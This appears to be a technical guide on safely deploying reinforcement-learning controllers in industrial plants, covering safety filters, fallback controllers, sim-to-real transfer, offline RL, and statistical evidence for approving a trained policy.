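The filter executes the first action and solves the problem again at the next step. In the tank example, a three-step horizon is enough for the filter to reject an open valve at 39 litres. If the model and the disturbance bound are right, each solution includes a safe continuation, so a solution also exists at the next step.

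Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used such a filter on a small drone. To set the disturbance bound, they compared the model's predictions with what the drone did. The largest error was 0.0205 in their first simulations but 0.1267 in the real flights. Because the real data contained many outliers, they set the bound at the average error plus three standard deviations, or 0.0515. This is a reasonable compromise, but the largest recorded error was more than twice the bound, so the formal guarantee did not cover every error they had already measured. They also softened the limits so that the filter's optimization problem always had a solution, which permits small violations.

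Predictive filters need the most computation of these methods. In simulation, a training step took 12 to 15 milliseconds with the filter and 2 to 3 without. The extra time can rule them out on a fast robot, but a plant controller that acts every three minutes has ample time, unless the plant model is slow to run.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The cage can also replace the policy altogether with a fallback controller, which is a trusted conventional controller such as the plant's existing PID loops. A monitor watches the plant and switches between the two. Engineers proposed this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in 1994 as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

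The switching rule depends on what the fallback controller can recover from. If full cooling needs 2 degrees to stop a fast temperature rise, the monitor has to switch at 88 °C, because at 90 °C it is too late. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, worked out such a rule for an upright pendulum on a rotating arm. With *x* for the angles and speeds, measured from the balanced position, and *P* for a matrix that describes the fallback's recoverable region, they calculated an instability index:

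index = *x*ᵀ*Px*

The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. The fallback takes over at 1 and returns control only when the index is below 0.1. Without this gap, the controllers could alternate rapidly and make the system unstable.

The guarantee depends on the estimate of the region. Nesti and colleagues tested the region's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the fallback failed. A heat exchanger can easily lose more than 5% of its capacity between cleanings, so a plant would need a test with wider variation.

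The theory also requires the monitor to check the predicted next state, since one bad action could take the system from inside the region to a state from which it can't recover. They skipped this step because time was short and their estimated region was much smaller than the true one, and the failure never occurred in their experiments. In a plant with minutes between decisions, the state can move much further in one step and there is time for the calculation, so the monitor should include the prediction.

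The index took less than half a microsecond to compute. The policy ran under Linux in one isolated part of the chip, while the monitor and the fallback ran under a real-time operating system in another. The monitor also switched to the fallback if the policy's output was late. The fallback therefore keeps running if the policy's software crashes, but this arrangement cannot replace independent hardware because both share a processor.

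### A cage on an engine test bench

Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, trained an agent directly on a single-cylinder research engine at RWTH Aachen University. The engine compresses a mixture of air, petrol and hot residual gas until it ignites by itself. This combustion is efficient and clean, but hard to control because the gas left over from each cycle affects the next. A single bad action could make the cylinder pressure rise fast enough to wreck the engine, so the team set a limit of 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation. They also wanted to avoid misfires, which do little harm but interrupt the test.

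The agent acted once per combustion cycle, 12.5 times a second. It chose the valve timing, which determines how much residual gas stays in the cylinder, and the injection times for petrol and ethanol. Its main task was to follow a changing target for the engine's load.

Nobody knew in advance which actions were safe, so the team mapped the limits first. A measurement program started from a stable setting and moved outwards in small steps along fixed directions, turning back when the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired. Because combustion varies from cycle to cycle, the program averaged the turning points over many visits. It also kept separate maps for different types of preceding cycle. The mapping took 68,000 cycles, or about an hour and a half of running.

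During training, a nearest-neighbour monitor compared each proposal with the map. It found the mapped directions closest to the proposed action and averaged their limits, giving more weight to directions that were closer or better measured:

permitted distance = weighted average of nearby limits + 0.15

The distance is 0 at the stable setting and 1 at the end of an actuator's range. If a proposal lay outside the boundary, the monitor moved it straight back towards the stable setting, stopping at the boundary. The tolerance of 0.15 permitted small violations so that the agent could learn the limits for itself. The agent also lost reward in proportion to the size of each correction, and for fast pressure rise, load errors and unstable combustion.

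At one load setting and for one type of preceding cycle, the monitor replaced 88.5% of the agent's proposed actions early in training. The share fell to 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000. The policy converged after about 50,000 cycles, which took 1.1 hours of running time, or about two hours with pauses for computing and occasional faults.

| Test after training | Agent | Neural-network controller |
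|---|---|---|
| Cycles above the pressure limit | 19 | 330 |
| Average excess in those cycles (bar per degree) | 0.61 | 1.18 |
| Typical load error (bar) | 0.137 | 0.107 |
| Thermal efficiency | 30.2% | 28.8% |

The comparison controller, which the team trained on the mapping data, could not take the pressure limit into account. The gap between 19 and 330 violations therefore shows the benefit of considering the limit at all, not the effect of the monitor alone. The cage also reduces risk without eliminating it, since 19 violations remained.

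In a second experiment, the agent had to raise ethanol's share of the fuel energy to 50%. This took the engine into conditions that the map did not cover, so the team switched the monitor off and relied on smaller exploratory steps. Over 120,000 cycles, violations per test fell from 159 to 4. Bedei and colleagues take this as evidence that a safe policy can adapt safely. But the first test used essentially the same policy that had produced 19 violations before. The increase may be due to the missing monitor, in which case the earlier, lower count depended on the monitor.

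The two hours of training were the smaller part of the commissioning work. The mapping took more engine time, and Bedei and colleagues call it a key limitation of their method. They also tuned the constants of each reward term and the learning settings by hand on the test bench, but do not report how long this took.

### Filtering after training or during it

Engineers can add a filter after training the policy or keep it in place throughout training. If the agent trains on the real plant, they need the filter throughout, because exploration would not be tolerable without it. In a simulator, either option is possible.

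A filter added after training is easier to change. Muraccioli and colleagues could add new limits without retraining. On a robot arm that stayed clear of its limits, their filter did not measurably change the movements. They warn that a filter may restrict exploration if the agent trains with it from the start.

The drawback appears when the best behaviour lies close to a limit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made a simulated drone fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area, so the filter had to intervene on every lap. They trained some agents without the filter and others with it. The agents trained with the filter started each episode from a state it could certify as safe, and their reward was penalised in proportion to the square of each correction. The best possible score was 250.

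| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Jerkiness with filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.22% |

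When the researchers added the filter to a policy trained without it, the policy lost a tenth of its score and flew jerkily. Training with the filter solved both problems and gave a score of 214. Training with an ordinary violation penalty gave 210, a small difference given that scores typically varied by about 14 points. The results were also close on the real drone, where the best filtered policy scored 316 and the best penalised one 312. The filter's large and reliable benefit was safety during learning, and the few remaining violations came from the softened limits.

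Filtered agents also needed fewer training steps. The fastest unfiltered agent took 1.8 times as many steps to pass a score of 200 as the fastest filtered one. But each filtered step took about five times as long to compute, so the filter added more time than it saved on this simulator. On a more detailed simulator, the filter lengthened each step by only about 14%. Needing fewer steps would therefore shorten training mainly where each step is already slow, as in a detailed plant model or the plant itself.

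Agents trained with a weak correction penalty learned to rely on the filter, just as the pendulum controller relied on its safeguard, and their scores collapsed when the researchers removed the filter (third column). A penalty of 10 preserved the score, but even these policies broke limits without the filter. The correction penalty therefore reduces dependence on the filter but does not justify removing it.

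### Action aliasing

A filter can also hinder learning. With the reactor's cap at 88 °C, the filter changes proposals of 89, 93 and 100 °C to 88 °C, so all three earn 80 euros an hour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. It does no harm while 88 °C is the best setpoint, but it can if a new feedstock makes 85 °C best. An agent that proposes 87 °C soon finds that 86 °C is better, whereas an agent that proposes 100 °C finds 99 °C just as good and may never lower its proposals below the cap.

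How much this matters depends on where the engineers put the filter. If they treat it as part of the plant, the learning algorithm stays the same and the agent only observes the results. If they make it the last layer of the policy, the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. Beyond the boundary, the result is always zero in the direction that leads straight back to safety. With the filter in the plant, a perfect estimate of each action's value would be equally flat in that direction, but real estimates are imperfect and often have enough slope to move the policy.

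Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable result is the same whether the filter is in the plant or in the policy. For algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and estimate only the value of states, even the individual updates are identical. But deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in the same state, did clearly better with the filter in the plant in three of four simulated tasks, including energy management for a building. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

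The usual remedy is the correction penalty, *w*‖*p* − *a*‖². In the reactor example, a proposal of 100 °C then loses 144*w* euros an hour and one of 99 °C loses 121*w*, so lowering the proposal reduces the penalty. This weight is easier to choose than the weight on a violation because the filter has already removed the extra earnings beyond the limit. In this example, any positive weight makes 88 °C better than 89 °C. The weight still needs testing, because large weights made performance much worse on a simulated pendulum.

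With suitable remedies, a filter inside the policy matched or outperformed one in the plant, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. For most plants, it is sensible to start by training with the filter as part of the plant and penalising corrections in proportion to their size. Masking avoids the problem because every action on the shortened list is different. This may help explain why Brorholt and colleagues got better results from shields active during learning than from those added afterwards, in tests that included two industrial cases.

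Engineers also have to decide which action the software credits with each reward. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the executed action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that algorithms which learn only from data gathered by their current policy, such as PPO, need the action the policy proposed.

### Signs that the cage is failing

A cage can hide a bad policy, because the filter keeps the plant within its limits by correcting the policy's unsafe actions. The logs should therefore record the proposed action, the executed action and the predicted next state for every step.

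| Sign | Likely causes | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Chattering: the action jumps back and forth at the boundary | The policy keeps pushing against the limit; the thresholds for switching controllers are too close together | Penalise corrections; let the filter look further ahead; widen the gap between thresholds |
| Constant intervention | The policy earns more beyond the limit; the disturbance bound is too cautious; the plant has drifted from the model | Compare predicted and measured states before changing the policy |
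| The policy cannot work without the cage | The agent trained with the cage but paid little or nothing for corrections | Raise the correction penalty, retrain, and repeat the test without the cage in a simulator |
| No feasible action | Limits conflict; a disturbance exceeded its bound | Switch to a response that engineers chose in advance |
| Stale sensors | A frozen transmitter; a delayed network message | Reject old readings and switch to a response that does not need them |

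A safety filter can fail to find a feasible action often enough that a plant should plan for it. On uneven simulated ground, the two versions of Muraccioli and colleagues' filter had infeasibility rates of about 5% and 11%. When the filter had no solution, the team either damped the robot's movements or ran the policy with only its torque limits until the filter had a solution again. The choice made no measurable difference to how long the robot kept walking. A plant should not copy the second option, because it removes most of the protection when the plant is in the greatest difficulty. A fallback controller is better if the plant can still recover.

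Stale sensor readings are the hardest fault to notice because the cage's own records look normal. If the reactor's temperature reading freezes at 85 °C, the barrier condition with *λ* = 0.1 keeps permitting a rise of half a degree a minute, and the log shows no violation however hot the reactor gets. Timestamps reveal late messages but not a stuck transmitter that keeps sending the same value. To detect a stuck transmitter, the monitor can check whether the reading still shows its usual noise. A fallback controller that uses the same transmitter is no help, so the response must work without the reading, such as cutting the heating to a fixed low rate.

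## Training away from the plant: simulators, recorded data and the gap to reality

A safety cage limits the damage an agent's mistakes can do, but the agent still has to make mistakes to learn. These were acceptable on the research engine at Aachen because no production depended on it. They usually are not acceptable in a working plant, so engineers move most of the learning elsewhere. An agent can learn in four settings, and many projects combine two of them.

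| Where the agent learns | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Equations and data for the equipment, the plant's control logic, measurements for calibration | The policy may depend on details that differ in the plant |
| Simulator learned from plant data | Records in which the actions varied | Predictions fail outside the recorded range, and errors build up from step to step |
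| Recorded data alone (offline RL) | Long records of measurements, actions and results | The agent overrates actions that the records do not contain |
| The plant itself | A safety cage, plant time, an algorithm that needs few trials | The agent learns only about conditions during the trial |

### Building and calibrating a physics simulator

A physics simulator calculates the plant's behaviour from equations for processes such as heat transfer and flow. It also has to reproduce the plant's local control loops, because a supervisory agent acts through them. Lademann and colleagues point out that manufacturers often do not provide details of this control logic. The simulator for the heating network at Darmstadt's ETA Research Factory uses Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems, and covers the equipment and both the supervisory and local control.

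Engineers then calibrate the simulator by adjusting uncertain values, such as a boiler's efficiency, until its output matches measurements. In *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, Lademann, Clement and colleagues compared an early version of the Darmstadt model with the real network for 24 hours under the conventional controller. The simulated electricity figure was 13.3% too low and the gas figure 11.6% too low. The version used to train the agent had errors of 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days.

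Several fitted values ended at the edge of the range the team had allowed, which suggests that errors remain in the model or the measurements. If an engineer allows a boiler efficiency of 85 to 95% and the best fit is exactly 95%, the fit is probably compensating for a mistake elsewhere. Errors can also cancel out in energy totals, as when the simulator predicts too much gas use by day and too little at night, and the totals do not test whether it predicts temperatures correctly.

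Detailed simulators can be very slow. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) trained agents for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The simulator needed about two seconds to simulate a tenth of a millisecond of the experiment, so a one-second experiment took more than five hours to simulate. Training took days or weeks, even with 1,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. For one task, the team cut training from about 40 hours to 10 by letting the agent, from the start of training, practise three parts of the experiment separately.

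### The Darmstadt network in simulation and in operation

The Darmstadt agent chose one of its 81 combinations of equipment settings every 180 seconds, with the running-time mask and the rule-based fallback in place. The team took these settings from the rule-based strategy. This made operation more stable but limited how far the agent could improve on that strategy.

The team compared the finished policy with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days, then over three days on the real network.

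| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, RL | Plant, rules | Plant, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Mean running time of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

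In simulation, RL cut operating costs by 18% and supplied heat slightly more reliably. In the plant, it cost about 4% more to run than the rules, and the temperature shortfall was three times as large.

The cost difference in the plant is too small to show which controller is cheaper. Three days is a short test, and the two real runs began from different states. A controller that starts with a full storage tank needs less gas. Lademann and colleagues attribute the agent's much lower total reward to the larger shortfall, which is harder to explain by the starting state alone. The plant figures also include any periods in which the fallback controller took over.

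The rule-based controller's results also changed between simulation and plant, with efficiency five percentage points higher in the plant, so the simulation gap is not simply the difference between 7.2 and 8.6 cents. Some of the change may come from comparing 90 simulated days with three days in the plant. Simulating the same three days from the measured starting states would separate this effect from errors in the simulator.

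The agent never used the second heat and power unit. It constantly switched the storage tank, which made the temperatures more stable but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues blame the discount factor, the lack of price and demand forecasts, and a reward that may not have encouraged long-term savings enough.

The agent behaved this way in the simulator as well, so these problems do not explain why its advantage disappeared in the plant. Lademann and colleagues attribute the loss to the simulator, because its results did not fully carry over to the plant despite the calibration, even though the predicted saving was three times the calibration error. A possible reason is that the team had checked the early version of the simulator under the conventional controller, and a simulator that is accurate for that controller's actions can be wrong for an agent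 that uses the storage tank very differently.

### Partial observation

The agent also lacked a complete view of the network. Hot water floats above cold water in the storage tank, and three temperature sensors cannot show exactly where the hot layer ends. Suppose the upper sensor and the middle one, halfway up the tank, read 80 °C, while the lower one, a sixth of the way up, reads 50 °C. Hot water could then fill anything from 50% to 83% of the tank, so the right action may differ even when the three readings are the same.

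A simulator calculates every temperature in the tank, so an engineer may give the agent values that no real sensor measures without noticing. The Darmstadt team avoided this by using only measurements available in the network, and it left out some that a typical plant would lack, such as each unit's gas consumption.

Past measurements can replace some of the missing information. Tracey and colleagues gave their agent the average error in the plasma current so far, which considerably reduced its steady-state error in simulation. A neural network with memory could learn to compute this average, but they thought it was more likely to adapt too closely to the simulator.

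### Better in simulation, worse on the machine

The tokamak experiments show that a policy can improve in simulation while getting worse in reality. The agent had to hold the plasma in a fixed shape, and the team measured the typical distance between the plasma's edge and the target edge.

| Policy | Error in simulation (cm) | Error on the machine (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 0.688 | 1.209 |
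| Updated training | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated training with a stricter reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but raised it by almost a quarter on the machine. The comparison used only one experiment per policy, but Tracey and colleagues concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the simulated error further.

The team had tried to prepare the agent for differences between the simulator and the machine. The simulator drew new values for three plasma properties, including electrical resistivity, at the start of each episode and added sensor noise at every step. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists this technique, domain randomisation, among those engineers often need when transferring a policy from a simulator. But in the experiment with the stricter reward, the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the training range, and the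 team suspects that this policy coped less well with such values.

Many of the differences are more ordinary. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained an agent on a simulated copy of a house in Madrid. Every half hour, it set the temperature of the heating water and opened or closed the valves for each zone. When the team moved the agent to the real, occupied house, it found several problems:

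- Two of the measurements the agent had used in simulation were not available in the house, so the team had to train again without them.
- The relays that controlled the valves sometimes lost their wireless connection. A valve could then stay in the wrong position until the next decision, half an hour later.
- The valves took one to two minutes to move, whereas the simulated ones moved instantly. This made little difference at half-hour intervals, but it could matter in a faster process.
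- Outdoor humidity and sunlight differed from the weather file. Adjusting the simulated weather improved the agent's performance in the house.
- Moisture from showers spread through open bathroom doors. The team had to extend the building model to reproduce it.

The final policy ran the heating from 24 March to 5 April 2026 and kept temperatures within the comfort ranges, except for brief peaks less than 1 °C above the range in one zone. The test shows that a policy trained only in simulation can run real equipment. It does not show that the policy saves energy, because the weather was mild and the team did not test the old controller in the house for comparison.

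### Simulators learned from plant data

If nobody can write down the equations that describe the plant, a neural network can learn to predict the plant's next state from recorded measurements and actions. The agent then trains on these predictions. Bloor and colleagues describe an agent that alternates between real and simulated experience, and each new batch of real data improves the model. This can greatly reduce the number of trials on the plant.

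Training favours whatever earns the most reward in the model, so the agent can learn to exploit the model's errors. Suppose a reactor's records stop at 86 °C and the model assumes that heat production rises linearly above that, although in many reactions it rises faster and faster. The agent may learn to run at 95 °C because the model wrongly predicts that the cooling system can remove the heat.

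Small errors also add up when each prediction is the starting point for the next. A model that underestimates heating by 0.1 degrees per step is 2 degrees too low after 20 steps. Keeping the simulated sequences short limits this accumulation but does not provide information about temperatures that the plant never reached.

### Why plant records rarely cover the limits

A well-run plant spends almost all its time in a narrow range, so even years of records contain little data from outside it. Suppose the reactor from the earlier sections has run for a year at a setpoint near 84 °C, and the temperature has never gone above 87 °C. Small setpoint changes show that each extra degree earns 10 euros an hour. The records contain no violations, so nothing in them shows that this trend ends near 90 °C. A network that extends the trend predicts a reward of 200 euros an hour at a setpoint of 100 °C,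 but with a penalty weight of 100, the true reward is −800.

An existing controller, such as a PID loop, responds to the same error, with the same history, in the same way each time, so the records rarely show two different actions in the same situation. They can also make cause and effect easy to confuse. Coolant flow is high when the reactor is hot because the controller opens the valve in response, and a careless analyst could conclude that coolant heats the reactor.

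Start-ups, shutdowns and product changes give more varied data because operators often run them by hand. *HOFLON* (2025) learned from records of a polymerisation reactor's start-ups and a paper machine's product changes. On average, it scored higher than the best recorded run. A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026), tests a value estimate that includes its own uncertainty and checks how well the data support the chosen actions. Its published code uses a simulator, so this is not yet evidence from a plant.

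### Learning from records alone

Offline RL trains a policy on a fixed set of records without trying actions on the plant. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) argues for using it instead of a simulator for chemical plants because realistic process behaviour is difficult to simulate. Offline RL avoids the gap between simulator and plant, but it introduces a gap between the situations in the records and those the new policy will create.

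An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm estimates the value of each action and favours the one with the highest estimate. Some estimates for actions missing from the recorded data will be too high by chance, and the algorithm tends to pick those actions. A trial on the plant would soon correct the mistake, but in offline training the inflated value feeds into the estimates for earlier steps and the error grows.

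Most remedies keep the policy close to the data. Some penalise differences between its actions and the recorded ones, while others lower the estimated value of actions unlike those in the data. Stronger restrictions make the policy safer to try but keep it closer to the old controller, with less room to improve on it.

Testing the policy on old records is also difficult. The basic method gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

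estimated return = average of (recorded return × product over all steps of new probability / old probability)

Each probability is the chance that the new policy or the old controller would choose the recorded action. If the old controller chose at random and agreed with the new policy half the time, only about one recorded run in 1,000 would agree for ten steps in a row. Most industrial controllers do not choose at random, so the weight is zero whenever the new policy would have acted differently, as Bloor and colleagues explain. They do not yet consider the method robust enough for process plants.

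### A data centre cooled by a policy trained on its records

Live tests of learned controllers remain uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment, even though the field had an early success. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane had already tested RL on the cooling systems of two commercial sites, using recorded data among other methods, and *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%.

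Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used no simulator. Their policy controlled cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, setting each unit's fan speed and water valve every five minutes. The air supplied to the servers had to stay below 25 °C.

The records covered 20 months in one room (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in the other (about 140,000). Fan speeds and valve positions varied little because PID loops had run the units throughout and operators had seldom changed the setpoints.

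To make better use of this data, the team first trained a model of the room's temperatures that linked each sensor to its neighbours and to the nearby cooling units. A second part of the model ran backwards in time, and training penalised disagreement between the two directions. The policy then maximised

*k* · *Q* − (proposed action − recorded action)² − disagreement between the two directions

where *Q* is the estimated long-run value of the proposed action. A larger *k* lets the policy move further from the old controller's behaviour. The last term discourages actions whose predicted effects are physically implausible.

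The team took several precautions:

- It evaluated candidate policies on recorded data and inspected their proposed actions before letting any of them control the equipment.
- The data centre's operator first allowed control of only four units in each room, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. PID loops ran the rest.
- The software discarded faulty readings and averaged the policy's latest five outputs to avoid sudden changes.

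The temperature limits appeared only as penalties in the reward, with no safety filter or hard constraint. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties alone may not be enough in unusual conditions.

The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 without violating a temperature or operating limit. The savings below are reductions in the ratio of cooling-unit energy to server energy.

| Units under the policy's control | Length of test | Saving, Room A | Saving, Room B |
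|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Three sessions of 6.5 to 7.5 hours | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | Six days | 16% | 16% |
| All | One day in Room A, 2.3 days in Room B | 21% | 20% |

The PID figures for all these comparisons come from two daytime sessions in May, but the tests with six or more units took place between September and November, so changes in the season or the equipment could account for part of the difference. Shorter comparisons just before and after the policy took over all the units also show a clear drop in consumption. The best evidence comes from Room B, where the policy ran four units for 14 days and PID loops ran them for the next 14. Cooling used less energy under the policy at every level of server load.

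The percentages apply only to the cooling units in the room, not to the chillers and pumps that supply them with cold water. In Room B, where the servers drew about 600 kilowatts, the cooling units' power fell from about 37 to 30 kilowatts. The policy saved energy by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly more. This could have shifted some of the power use to the water system, but the team found no noticeable change in its pump speed or water temperature.

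The clean safety record deserves some caution because the PID loops also kept the air below 25 °C during their 14 days. To compare methods under stricter conditions, the team built a small test room with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a limit of 22 °C. Two other learned controllers, trained on the same records, saved energy but let the air exceed the limit. One of them used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the value of unfamiliar actions but evidently does not guarantee safe temperatures. Zhan and colleagues' policy stayed within the limit in all its six-hour tests.

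The data centre project succeeded and the Darmstadt project did not, but they had different equipment, algorithms and existing controllers, so the comparison does not prove that recorded data is a better basis for training than simulators. It is also weak evidence about the value of constraint handling, because neither team repeated its trial with a different way of handling the limits. The Darmstadt project used a mask, penalties and a fallback controller and still lost the advantage it had in simulation, while the data centre project relied mainly on penalties and gradual expansion.

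### Finishing the training on the plant

Some projects train a first policy on recorded data and then let it continue learning in operation. Bloor and colleagues describe doing this on an open photobioreactor, in which algae grow in sunlight. An agent first learned to regulate acidity by imitating a PID controller, then adjusted its policy daily on the real reactor. It tracked its target better and needed less control effort.

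Starting from a competent policy avoids the worst early mistakes, but further learning still requires exploration and therefore a safety cage. Further learning can also fit the policy too closely to recent conditions. A heating agent that learns on the plant from April to September gains no experience of frost, and its updates may weaken what it learned about winter in the simulator. Engineers can keep older data in the training set and repeat the winter tests after each update.

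### Practical checks

Engineers should first check how well the simulator predicts behaviour near the limits. They can leave records of trips, start-ups and the hottest days out of calibration, then test the simulator on them. They should compare the quantity that has the limit, such as peak temperature, because a simulator that predicts total energy well can still predict temperature badly. If the simulator underestimates peaks by up to 1.5 degrees, an agent with a real limit of 90 °C should train with a limit of 88.5 °C or lower. Where no such records exist, small planned setpoint changes under the existing controller can extend the data towards the limit.

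Varying the simulator's parameters prepares the policy for errors that calibration missed. The ranges should cover wear, fouling and seasonal changes, and should be wider for any value that calibration pushed to its bound. A good average over the range can hide failures at its edges, so the edges need separate tests. Manjavacas and colleagues tested a policy in an earlier simulated house with worse windows, insulation and draughts than in training. Temperatures strayed from the comfort range by about 0.1 °C on average in most cases and about 0.5 °C in the worst, but energy use rose in every case.

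The simulator should also include sensor and communication faults. Engineers can freeze a reading, shift it by a few degrees, delay it by one or more steps or drop a command on its way to a valve. The test should include all the software that will surround the policy. In the data centre, for example, five outputs were averaged, so a sudden change in the policy's decision took 20 minutes to reach full effect. That delay may be harmless in a server room but dangerous in a reactor that can overheat in ten minutes.

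The existing controller should go through the same tests. If the simulator cannot reproduce its known costs and temperatures, there is little reason to trust the saving predicted for the new policy. On the plant, the two controllers should alternate over periods with similar loads and starting temperatures, and each should run long enough for the effects of the previous one to fade. Manjavacas and colleagues warn that this takes time with underfloor heating, because heat from the first controller stays in the floor long after the switch.

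## Deciding whether a trained controller may go live

The people responsible for a plant need more than good simulator results before they let a trained policy control it. The Darmstadt agent's simulated savings, for example, disappeared in the plant. An approver also needs to know which conditions the tests covered, how often the policy failed, and what takes over if it fails in operation.

### The approval file

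For the reactor in the earlier sections, the approval file might contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Operating range | Feed at 80 to 110% of the design rate; cooling water at 8 to 24 °C; all temperature sensors working |
| Stress tests | A fouled cooler; a valve that responds a minute late; a frozen sensor, to check that the fallback takes over |
| Acceptable failure rate | Above 90 °C on at most one day in 100 |
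| Fallback | The existing PID loops, which can recover the reactor from any state in the operating range |
| Version record | The exact policy, safety cage, simulator and settings behind the test results |

The operating range should be defined by quantities the plant measures, so that software can switch to the fallback when one of them goes out of range. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend such thresholds for returning to non-AI control, along with a known good state the owner can restore from a backup.

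The acceptable failure rate should follow from the hazard analysis. An agent that fails on one day in 100 fails between three and four days a year. If about one such day in 37 leads to a trip, the agent places about one demand on the interlock every ten years.

The agencies accept crude models for the earliest tests, because tests on them can be repeated quickly, but want realistic tests outside production before any test on the plant. The logs should identify the agent separately from people and other machines, so that an investigator can tell who or what changed a setpoint.

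### What a clean test record proves

If a policy fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 runs without a failure, an approver can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. A policy that fails in 1% of runs would still pass all 300 about one time in 20. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

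| Independent runs | Upper bound, no failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Testing for rare events on the plant takes impractically long. Showing with the same confidence that an agent trips an interlock no more than once in ten years would require 30 years of operation without a trip. A simulator can cover 30 years quickly, but this only shows how often the agent trips the interlock in simulation.

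The runs must also be independent. The data-centre policy of Zhan and colleagues ran for more than 2,000 hours without a violation, but consecutive hours in a server room are very similar. If each day counts as one run, the record contains about 83 runs and supports a failure rate below 3.6% per day. Even that bound is optimistic, because neighbouring days share the same season.

Choosing the candidate with the best test results weakens the evidence further. Suppose engineers train 20 policies that each fail in 1% of runs, and test each one 300 times. There is about a 63% chance that at least one policy has no failures, and the engineers would submit that one. If a policy fails a test and the engineers retrain it until it passes, that test no longer counts as independent evidence. The final test needs conditions that nobody used to train, repair or choose the policy.

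An approver who relies on testing alone needs 300 clean runs for a 1% bound on the failure rate, whether the agent trained with a penalty, a multiplier or a safety filter. Better constraint handling can make a policy more likely to pass the test.

### Certification with DEPLOY-RL

Random tests seldom reach the conditions where a policy is weakest, and deliberately hard tests exaggerate how often it will fail. *DEPLOY-RL* uses both, for separate purposes. It reports trials on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant with 52 measurements, 12 controls and 21 types of disturbance.

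The procedure starts with a deployment contract. This specifies the mix of conditions the policy must handle (70% normal and 30% stressed), the largest acceptable share of failed runs (5%), the permitted risk of a wrong approval (10%) and the fallback controller. Each simulated run then gets a score:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time as a share of the run)

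Tail risk measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. A run fails if it scores below 0.8, so a run can break limits and still pass. On the paper machine, the weight of the paper must stay within 2% of its target and the moisture within 1.5%. Suppose the machine is outside these limits for 48 minutes of an eight-hour run, takes 48 minutes to recover and has a tail risk of 0.3. The run scores 1 − (0.05 + 0.09 + 0.02) = 0.84 and passes. An owner whose limits must never be broken would have to fail any run with a violation.

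**Searching for the boundary.** The software looks for the conditions in which the policy goes from passing to failing. A statistical model predicts the score for each combination of stresses, such as sensor noise and actuator delay. The next test is the combination with the highest value of

−(distance of the predicted score from 0.8) + 2 × uncertainty + γ × relevance

Conditions that are common under the contract have high relevance. During the search, γ rises from 0.5 towards 2. Suppose a short delay has a predicted score of 0.82 and a relevance of 2, while a very long delay has a predicted score of exactly 0.80 and a relevance of 0.1. If both have an uncertainty of 0.05 and γ is 0.5, the short delay gets a value of 1.08 and the very long delay gets 0.15. The software tests the short delay because an error there would matter more in operation. The search takes about 150 runs per policy.

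**Rating the policy.** A neural network, trained on 200 other policies, turns the search results into a risk rating between 0 and 1.

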